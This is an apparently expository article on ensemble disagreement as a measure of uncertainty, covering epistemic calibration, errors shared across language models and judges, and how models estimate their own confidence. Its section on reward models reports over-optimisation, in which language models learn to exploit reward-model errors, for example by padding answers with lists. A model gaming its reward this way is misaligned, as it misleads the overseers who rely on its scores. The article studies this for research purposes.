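A repeat of the comparison used 1.2 million New York taxi rides, split into 100 separate data sets. Five networks were trained on each set to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. The total variance was about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed. A deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, which is most of the variance from the seed and about two thirds of the total.

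In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) draw a more favourable conclusion from similar findings. They simulated fresh data sets by randomly reweighting the training examples, and in most tasks they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted versions. The data's contribution to epistemic uncertainty averaged 11% of the random seed's on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), 30% on the much larger ImageNet, 37% on news articles, and 66% on only 900 images of skin lesions. The uncertainty estimates from deep ensembles were between 84% and 98% of the seed's contribution and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order. Since the seed contributed more than the data in all four tasks, Jain and Bates argue that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

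The two teams largely agree on what an ensemble measures but differ on what it should be compared with. Jain and Bates prove that their estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct in large samples if some setting of the network's weights reproduces the truth, though they acknowledge that this can be a tenuous assumption for deep networks. Their total epistemic uncertainty is therefore the variation between possible training runs, which leaves out the approximation error and estimation bias that Jiménez and colleagues include.

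Two of the four tasks also kept an earlier stage of training fixed. In the skin-lesion task, a single pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the ensemble's members trained only on those numbers. If that network discards some detail of an image, no member can recover it, and changing the seeds or reweighting the data won't reveal the loss. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies a similar arrangement in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its three-member ensembles share one frozen encoder, the part that turns observations into numbers. Its explanation of how disagreement behaves depends on that sharing, and it warns that world models that learn their encoders may behave differently.

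### When disagreement depends on the training settings

Even the variation due to the random seed does not directly measure ignorance. Suppose a simple model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. Training adjusts w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ has no effect on the predictions for that data. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each ensemble member predicts its own starting value of w₂. Doubling the scale of the starting values therefore doubles the standard deviation of the predictions, even though the data and the truth have not changed.

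Young proves a general version of this for models that fit their training data exactly. If the starting weights have scale α, the ensemble's variance at a new input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training data leave undetermined. This variance can be far above or below the real uncertainty, depending on α.

The opposite happens in networks that train on many tasks to predict from examples in their input. If training succeeds, every ensemble member gives the best possible forecast for what it has seen, so the members agree. On Young's two-button machine from the first section, each would give a 50% chance that the untried button lights the red lamp. That forecast is right, but disagreement is zero even though one press would remove a full bit of ignorance. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the real epistemic uncertainty stayed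 the same.

### Can a loss function reward honest doubt?

Some methods train one network, instead of an ensemble, to estimate its own uncertainty. The network makes a *second-order* prediction, which is a distribution over probabilities rather than a single probability. For rain, the distribution might be centred on 70%, with most of its weight between 50% and 90%. Training such a network is difficult because the data record only whether each day was rainy or dry, not how uncertain the network should have been.

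Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common approach, which draws a probability from the network's distribution and charges the average loss of such draws. With the Brier score, this average is

(outcome − mean of the distribution)² + variance of the distribution

Any spread adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the network reports none. A network trained this way should report complete certainty that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, whether it has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses or 7,000 in 10,000. Developers can add a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a flat one, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, deep evidential regression, which trains a network to report its own uncertainty, had a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 100 training points and a systematic error of 0.27.

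Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the analysis to losses in general. No loss function can make honesty the single best policy for every learner, because the expected loss depends on a belief only through its mean. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and considers these equally likely. Both expect heads with probability one half on the toss that will determine their loss, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If "certainly fair" is the single best report for the first learner, it is also the single best report for the second, who doesn't believe it.

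For two broad classes of loss functions, which they describe as "not entirely exhaustive", their formal theorems make the stronger claim that an honest report can do worse than a dishonest one. This seems too strong for the first class, at least with two possible outcomes. The Brier score of the distribution's mean belongs to that class, and no report beats an honest one under it. But this loss depends only on the mean, so a learner has no incentive to report the spread correctly.

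Two tosses of the same coin would help distinguish a learner that believes the coin is fair from one that believes it always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. The first expects the tosses to match half the time, and the second expects them to match every time. Most training sets, however, have only one outcome for each input. Bengs and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learning how uncertain to be about the probabilities themselves requires a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

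### Epistemic calibration

A more hopeful proposal is to test whether a model's disagreement is the right size. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model *epistemically calibrated* if, in every group of inputs that receive the same set of member predictions, the outcome occurs as often as the average prediction implies. Suppose that on some days both members of a two-member ensemble predict a 70% chance of rain, and on equally many other days one predicts 50% and the other 90%. Ordinary calibration of the average requires only that it rain on 70% of all these days, so it could rain on 80% of the days when the members agree and 60% of the days when they disagree. Epistemic calibration requires 70% in each group.

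Hoarau shows that this is the same as requiring the variance of the members' predictions to equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency. On days when one member predicts a 50% chance of rain and the other predicts 90%, the variance is 0.04. If it rains on 70% of those days, both members are off by 0.2, and the average squared distance is also 0.04. If it rains on only 60% of them, the average squared distance rises to 0.05 and the model fails the requirement.

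A theorem in the paper states that once we know an epistemically calibrated model's average prediction, disagreement among its members gives no further information about the outcome. In the example, it rains on 70% of the days with an average forecast of 70%, whether or not the members agree, so disagreement doesn't help us decide which of those forecasts to double-check. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a related finding from simulations of classifiers that share a source of ambiguity. With a fixed number of cases to review, choosing those with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than choosing those with the most uncertain average prediction.

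Hoarau describes the theorem as complementing the argument of Jiménez and colleagues rather than refuting it. This is right, because the two concern different errors. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for each input, whereas Hoarau compares it with the frequency in a group. Five copies of the earlier forecaster, who says 50% every day although it rains every second day, are perfectly epistemically calibrated, but every forecast is 50 percentage points from the true probability.

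Testing for epistemic calibration also requires labels, meaning true outcomes for a sample of inputs like those the model will receive in use. The test groups inputs by the combination of predictions they receive and compares each group's average prediction with the actual outcomes. With ten members and five intervals for each member's prediction, there are nearly ten million possible groups, so in practice the tester has to merge similar combinations.

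Hoarau tested a Bayesian logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. It was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated on artificial data for which a straight boundary was best, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it was among the worst of the methods for which Hoarau designed the test. Its spread was reliable when its assumptions held, but Hoarau needed the labels to find out where they failed.

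### When members diverge

Disagreement can reveal a wrong model if the members react differently to data unlike their training data. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, tested this on networks that learn from simulated data how to infer an unknown quantity from real data. Each simulated data set had ten readings scattered around a constant θ, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Five networks learned to turn these readings into a posterior for θ. On data like the training data, the largest disagreement between two posteriors equalled a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations.

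The researchers then gave the networks readings with a bump in the middle, which the simulator could not produce. Once the bump was higher than about 0.013, only slightly more than the noise in a single reading, the disagreement began to rise clearly above its usual level. Training had made the networks agree only on flat data, so their answers for data with a bump depended on their random starting weights. The comparison with the usual level matters because large disagreement on familiar data could hide the rise.

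In this example, an ordinary chi-squared test detects bumps of about the same size. It checks whether the ten readings scatter around a flat line more than the noise would explain. Alvey and colleagues recommend such tests as a first check because they take less computation. In their view, the ensemble's advantage is that the analyst does not have to specify in advance what a correct or incorrect model would look like.

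Large disagreement also proves that at least one member is wrong, whatever the true value of θ is. If two members' estimates of θ are 0.10 apart, at least one is off by 0.05 or more. Like the specification tests, disagreement gives a lower limit on error but no upper limit. Alvey and colleagues acknowledge that low disagreement does not guarantee accuracy, since all the networks could settle on the same wrong answer.

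Suppose a faulty instrument added 0.05 to all ten readings in their example. The readings would look like an ordinary data set in which θ is 0.05 higher, and the networks have trained on thousands of those, so they would agree on a value about 16 posterior standard deviations from the truth. The chi-squared test would find nothing unusual either. To discover the fault, someone would have to measure θ with a different instrument.

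## How large are shared errors in today's models?

When researchers train the same language model several times from different random seeds, disagreement between the copies accounts for roughly 5% to 15% of the error that a better model could remove, and the copies share the rest. Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, and in most studies the more accurate models share more of them. These results come mainly from next-word prediction and exam-style questions, so they are only a rough guide to errors in actual use.

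### Splitting a language model's loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would have some loss, E, because nobody writes in a fully predictable way. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the loss above this floor, the *reducible loss*, into two parts:

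average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

Combining the predictions of an ensemble's members removes part of their reducible loss. That part is visible, and the reducible loss that remains is invisible. The invisible part includes approximation error and any errors the members share because they trained on the same data in the same way.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine predictions by averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the next word is "bank" and another gives 60%. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the combined probability is 78.6%, and the combined loss is 0.067 lower than the average of the two models' losses, whether or not the next word is "bank". Anyone with the predictions can therefore compute the visible part, but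 the invisible part requires an estimate of E.

They made 72 comparisons between public models with 14 million to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models differed mainly in their random seeds in 28 comparisons, and also in their release, training recipe or generation in the rest. They added 35 settings of their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. The test text for the public models came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data.

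One of the public families, Delphi, has three models with different seeds at each of eleven sizes. The average loss fell from 0.665 per byte of text at 447 million parameters to 0.446 at 9.7 billion. If the floor is 0.334, the reducible loss fell from 0.331 to 0.113. Disagreement, scaled up to estimate its value for an unlimited number of models, fell from 0.031 to 0.016. The visible share of the reducible loss therefore rose from 9% to 14%. Across all the families with different seeds, this share ranged from 5% for a model with 7 million parameters to 15% for one with 6.9 billion.

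Both parts shrink roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

visible part ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20

invisible part ∝ N^(−α), with α between 0.17 and 0.33

Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 17–37% and the invisible part by 32–53%. The estimates of α come from 28 of the public comparisons and the 35 small-model settings. α is larger than γ in every family, so the visible share grows with size. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 13% to 33%, so at least two thirds of the reducible loss would still be invisible.

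More varied training increased disagreement only slightly. Pairs of Qwen models from two generations, with different data and training procedures, had a fitted disagreement of 0.029 at a billion parameters, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for families whose members differed only in their random seeds.

### How much depends on the floor?

Nobody knows the true value of E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it from how losses level off as models grow. Their best fit was 0.317, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss any model they tested achieved on this text. The table applies different floors to the Delphi measurements.

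| Assumed floor, E | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

In every row, most of the reducible loss is invisible. The growth with size is less certain, because it is small at the bottom of the plausible range of floors and reverses if the floor is zero. For the public families, it reverses at floors between 0.14 and 0.20. If the floor were that low, the loss of the best model in the study could still fall by at least 40%, which seems unlikely but is hard to rule out.

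The form of the laws is also uncertain. A single power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. Extrapolated far enough, the single law would make the visible share exceed 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the laws would have to break down. The fits did not include models large enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

Disagreement can help locate errors even when the visible share is low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth to find where in a text the smaller models were most wrong. At the largest sizes in four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error, while a single model's own uncertainty explained 10% to 27%. However, for Qwen and Delphi, the stronger model came from the same family as the models being tested, so any mistake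 the whole family makes would count as correct.

Next-token loss is also a poor measure of an error's consequences. Giving the wrong maximum dose for a rare drug adds almost nothing to a model's average loss, because few texts mention that dose. Much of the model's reducible loss may instead come from names and phrasing. The visible share of dangerous medical errors could therefore be much higher or lower than 10%. Disagreement on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs was often several times higher than on ordinary web text, but without a floor for those texts we can't say what share of the error it represents.

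### One large model or several smaller ones

Training an ensemble costs money that a developer could spend on one larger model. The ensemble predicts better only if combining its members lowers the loss more than the extra size would. In one comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, two models with 371 million parameters each had a combined loss of 0.559. A single model with about twice as many parameters, trained on the same data, had a loss of 0.565. But a model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data at the same cost as the pair, had almost exactly the same loss as the pair.

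Most ensembles in the study did worse than the larger model on ordinary text. Because disagreement shrinks more slowly than the rest of the loss, the fitted laws predict that ensembles will do better at large enough sizes. For one family, at equal training compute, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For another, with the amount of training data held fixed, it is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion. These ranges are so wide that the prediction is of little help in planning a training run.

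Until then, a developer who chooses an ensemble over a single larger model usually gives up some accuracy for a warning signal that covers a small part of the error. The larger model reduces errors that the ensemble's members would share, but it has no members whose disagreement can be monitored.

### Copies that share most of their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way and then continue from that point several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their small models and compared the results with fully independent training. The share of disagreement lost was approximately

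0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

If the models share the first tenth of their training, their disagreement falls by about 31%. It falls by 63% if they share half and by 82% if they share nine tenths.

The models in many practical ensembles have even more in common. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a trained network and trains a small set of added parameters. In the experiments, pairs of LoRA copies that branched 62.5% of the way through training disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs in which all the parameters kept changing. By the formula, these LoRA copies disagree roughly a tenth as much as independent models do. If disagreement between independent models reveals 10% of the reducible loss, disagreement between such copies would reveal about 1%.

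Developers usually fine-tune a model after nearly all of its training is over, so the loss of diversity should be even greater. The formula can't give the exact figure, because it predicts that models that share all their training keep 14% of their disagreement, when they would be identical.

Fine-tuned copies of one model may still disagree usefully about what they learned in fine-tuning, particularly if each was trained on different examples. Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that that study compared them with other fine-tuned copies of one model, which also lack the diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

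Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not help much either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a late-branching model for differing from its twin, disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the average member became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit. Most of the new disagreement came from mistakes that the reward introduced.

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, take a different approach. They train several LoRA adapters (sets of added parameters) on one frozen model and give each example mainly to the adapters that already explain it well. The loss for an example is

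−(1/α) × log(average over adapters of p^α)

where p is the probability an adapter gives to the correct answer. The α here is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the scaling exponent. When it is near zero, every adapter has to explain all the data, and at one, only the combined prediction counts. If some raters prefer cautious answers and others prefer direct ones, a higher α lets the adapters specialise, so that a conflict in the data shows up as disagreement. But if all the raters make the same mistake, there is no conflict to reveal, and every adapter inherits whatever the frozen model lacks.

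### The same mistakes from different developers

Models from different companies are trained separately and on partly different data, which might make their errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

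On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but accuracy mattered more than company on Helm. According to the fitted regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on about 74%.

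Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 88% of the time, their similarity is about 0.36. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

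Shared errors also distort grading. In the same study, a large Qwen model used as a judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

Errors in the answer keys could explain some of the trend with accuracy. Suppose 2% of the keys to four-option questions are wrong, and two models make independent, random mistakes. If each model is actually right 80% of the time, they will give the same answer on 46% of the questions both appear to miss. If each is right 95% of the time, this rises to 87%, because both models answered most of those questions correctly and the key was wrong. Tempting wrong options can also lead otherwise dissimilar models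 to the same mistake.

Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain all shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, partly on simple curated statements with almost no labelling errors. On those statements, the models' errors still had an average correlation of about 0.28.

### Newer models and joint failures

More recent studies also find large shared errors, though they don't all confirm the trend with capability. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, can produce a correct answer to those problems. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 multiple-choice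 questions that all 37 of its models missed, sometimes with the same wrong answer.

Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If it fails exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, all three never fail together. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases. For the 67 real models, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail together on about 2% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

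Seventeen problems are few, and a wrong answer key or an overly strict automatic grader could account for some of them. But Chen also found shared failures on a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, where all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%.

Models can all agree and still be wrong, even on simple tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine models' answers carried about as much information as those of 2.2 independent judges. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so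 some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A high correlation between errors can come from randomness in the outcomes as well as from shared ignorance. For example, two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have identical errors on every toss.

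*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini deviated least from the desired response, and their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12 across tasks. Several less accurate models had correlations of around 0.90 with each other. This contradicts the idea that better models always share more errors, though with only 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36.

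### Does it help to choose a checker from another family?

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing the two models from different families reduced the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate did not fall.

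How often two checkers accept the same false claim depends on their individual accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims, both will accept 4.2% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. If each accepts only 5%, both will accept 2.0% even at the higher correlation. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

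Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. If both accept only the second claim, they also share an error, but the method misses it because their answers are as consistent as they would be if both models were right.

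On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions alone established a lower limit of 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, no better lower limit is possible, nor any upper limit below 100%. Econometricians found the same asymmetry for misspecification.

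### Reward models that make the same mistake

Shared errors do more damage when another system learns to exploit them. A *reward model* predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to score well on it. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to produce answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

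One defence against reward model errors is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose a good answer gets 7, 6 and 8 out of 10, so its lowest score is 6. A bad answer that only one model overrates might get 10, 3 and 2, so it loses to the good answer. But if all three models overrate a bad answer padded with impressive-looking lists, it might get 9, 9 and 8. It then beats the good answer, and training will push the language model towards more answers like it.

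*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested this defence and a penalty for disagreement among the reward models. Both methods worked well, particularly for picking the best of many answers. However, the training labels and the final scores both came from a larger reward model, so the experiment did not include systematic errors in human ratings.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some error patterns. For example, language models trained to be helpful learned to write more of their answers as lists, which all the reward models overrated. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which fits the later results on late branching.

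Developers also use language models as judges to supply rewards, and these judges share errors. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, Kohli's nine models again provided only about two votes' worth of information. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that on this test, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a less accurate open-weight one. Neither study trained a language model against its judges, so the effect of these correlations on over-optimisation is still unknown. But adding a second leading judge from another company may give a developer little more independence than adding one from the same company.

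## Can a language model tell when it is confidently wrong?

A language model's confidence is often a good guide to whether it is guessing, but a poor guide to errors the model makes every time. Training on questions with known answers helps, mainly for similar questions. Without any known answers, no method can guarantee that the model's confidence is justified, even one that uses the model's internal activity.

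### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The user could measure the model's confidence in four ways.

*Token probabilities* require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to choose its words, but they depend on the wording as well as the fact. If the model gives 30% each to "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney", each answer looks doubtful on its own, although all three name the same city.

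*Stated confidence* is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. In a variant, the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested this variant in 2022 and found the probabilities fairly well calibrated, which was early evidence that models could assess their own answers.

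*Consistency* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a detailed test of *semantic entropy*, which first groups the answers by meaning and then computes

−Σ q log₂ q

where q is the share of answers in each group. If eight of ten answers mean Sydney and two mean Canberra, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean Sydney, it is zero.

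An *internal classifier*, or probe, is a simple formula that uses the numbers a network computes while producing an answer to predict whether that answer is right. Researchers train it on many of the model's answers, each labeled right or wrong.

| Method | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Guesses between several likely answers | Wrong answers that the model strongly favours |
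| Stated confidence | Errors on topics where the model has learned to express doubt | Errors that also mislead the model's verdict |
| Consistency | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
| Internal classifier | Errors like those in its training labels | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of task |

A model's repeated answers to a question resemble an ensemble in which every member is the same network. The answers differ only in the random choice of words, so they share any error in what the model has learned. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they did not expect it to catch errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong.

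### Two worlds that look the same to the model

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if 900 of the answers are right, but its confidence is 90 percentage points too high if they are all wrong.

The model computes its answers and confidences from the questions and its weights, so they are the same in both worlds, as are its internal activity and anything it writes when asked to check its work. A method that uses only this information must therefore give the same estimate of the calibration error in both worlds. An estimate of 45 points is off by 45 in each world, and any other estimate is further off in at least one.

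*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. Wang claims that, in the main case, any estimate made without labels can be off by at least one half. The proof needs a small repair because it compares a calibrated world with one in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 100 percentage points, which is impossible at any confidence above zero. The argument works if every answer in the second world is wrong instead, and the minimum worst-case error is then half the model's average confidence.

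Asking a second model to judge the answers does not avoid the problem if the judge has no access to the truth, because its verdicts are also the same in both worlds. The judge may know facts that the first model lacks, but someone has to check its verdicts to find out, and different models often share errors.

Wang concludes that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration". This overstates the result, which is about the worst case and doesn't consider how plausible each world is. Most people would dismiss the world in which all 1,000 answers are wrong, and they would usually be right, but they would be relying on outside knowledge, such as how similar models did on earlier tests.

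A model's confidence can also help predict which of its answers are right. Wang tested three models on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95 between confidence and accuracy. Wang could calculate these correlations only because MMLU comes with an answer key.

A model's confidence can rank its answers usefully even when it is badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to half its answers and 70% to the other half, and is right on 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. A user who can check only some of the answers should start with the less confident half. But a user who takes the 99% literally will expect one error per hundred of those answers, when there are actually about twenty.

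Wang also reports that confidence usually has no significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap. This is weak evidence that confidence is uninformative, because Wang groups answers by confidence and compares the groups, and some reported p-values match comparisons of only three or four groups. With so few groups, even a strong relationship could easily fail to reach significance.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

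Developers who have labels for some questions can use them to train a model to judge its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn from such training. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

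For each question, they computed two numbers from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Consistency was

1 − H/log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always chooses the same option. For example, suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

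Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the trained models gave their estimates through an added numerical output instead of writing them.

The learned confidence behaved differently across subjects. The correlations below are for the model Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on four-option questions.

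| Test subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model's learned confidence was far too high on many medical questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the result of random guessing, although its real accuracy was close to zero on many questions. Across the ten models, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on science and medicine, by an average of 0.12, but more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27.

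Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number. The training data excluded these but included additions and subtractions with the same numbers, as well as harder multiplications. The medical test covered fields separate from those in the training data, such as ophthalmology. When the models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science and medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely. Over 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as distance from the training questions grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

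A model can reasonably base its confidence on the consistency of its answers when it has no better evidence. Suppose a model strongly favours one option on each of 100 questions from a new field, and is right on 85 of them. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best prediction is an 85% chance of being right on every question. That prediction is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the 15 errors from the 85 correct answers. If the model were right on only 50 of the questions, its answers would look just as consistent, and 85% would be far too high.

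Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking with what an outside observer could learn by noting where the model answers questions well. In their view, consistency tracking works on any topic because it measures a property of the model's own state. They suggest that a false belief may be as firmly fixed in a model as a true one, because the training text contains both, and that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside."

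Other evidence also suggests that models can predict facts about themselves without examining their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the models' success did not show that they had special access to their own states.

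The results of Yax and colleagues leave open whether the learned confidence contains information about accuracy beyond what consistency provides. Their models were also small and answered without writing out any reasoning. A model that works through a calculation in two ways could discover a mistake it would otherwise make every time.

### Information a model has but does not report

A model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that its stated confidence does not reflect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared classifiers with other methods of detecting errors on four small open models. They measured each method's *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

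Their classifiers worked best when they read the network's activity at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows the results for Mistral-7b-instruct when all three methods focused on those words. The pronoun questions test whether gender stereotypes mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to.

| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
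|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Internal classifier | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the pronoun questions, the model's own verdict was worse than chance. The model tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones, possibly because the stereotype behind the wrong answer also influenced the verdict. The classifier's advantage was smaller on trivia with a Llama model, where it scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for token probabilities.

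Confident errors were much harder to detect than uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues asked each trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained classifiers to identify each pattern from the model's activity during a single answer. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

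In another test, a classifier chose the most promising of the 30 answers to each question. This improved accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, including on questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. A majority vote fails on such questions almost by definition, which makes the classifier look good by comparison. But the result still shows that the activity contained useful information about which answer was right. Choosing among the answers can't help if none of the 30 is correct.

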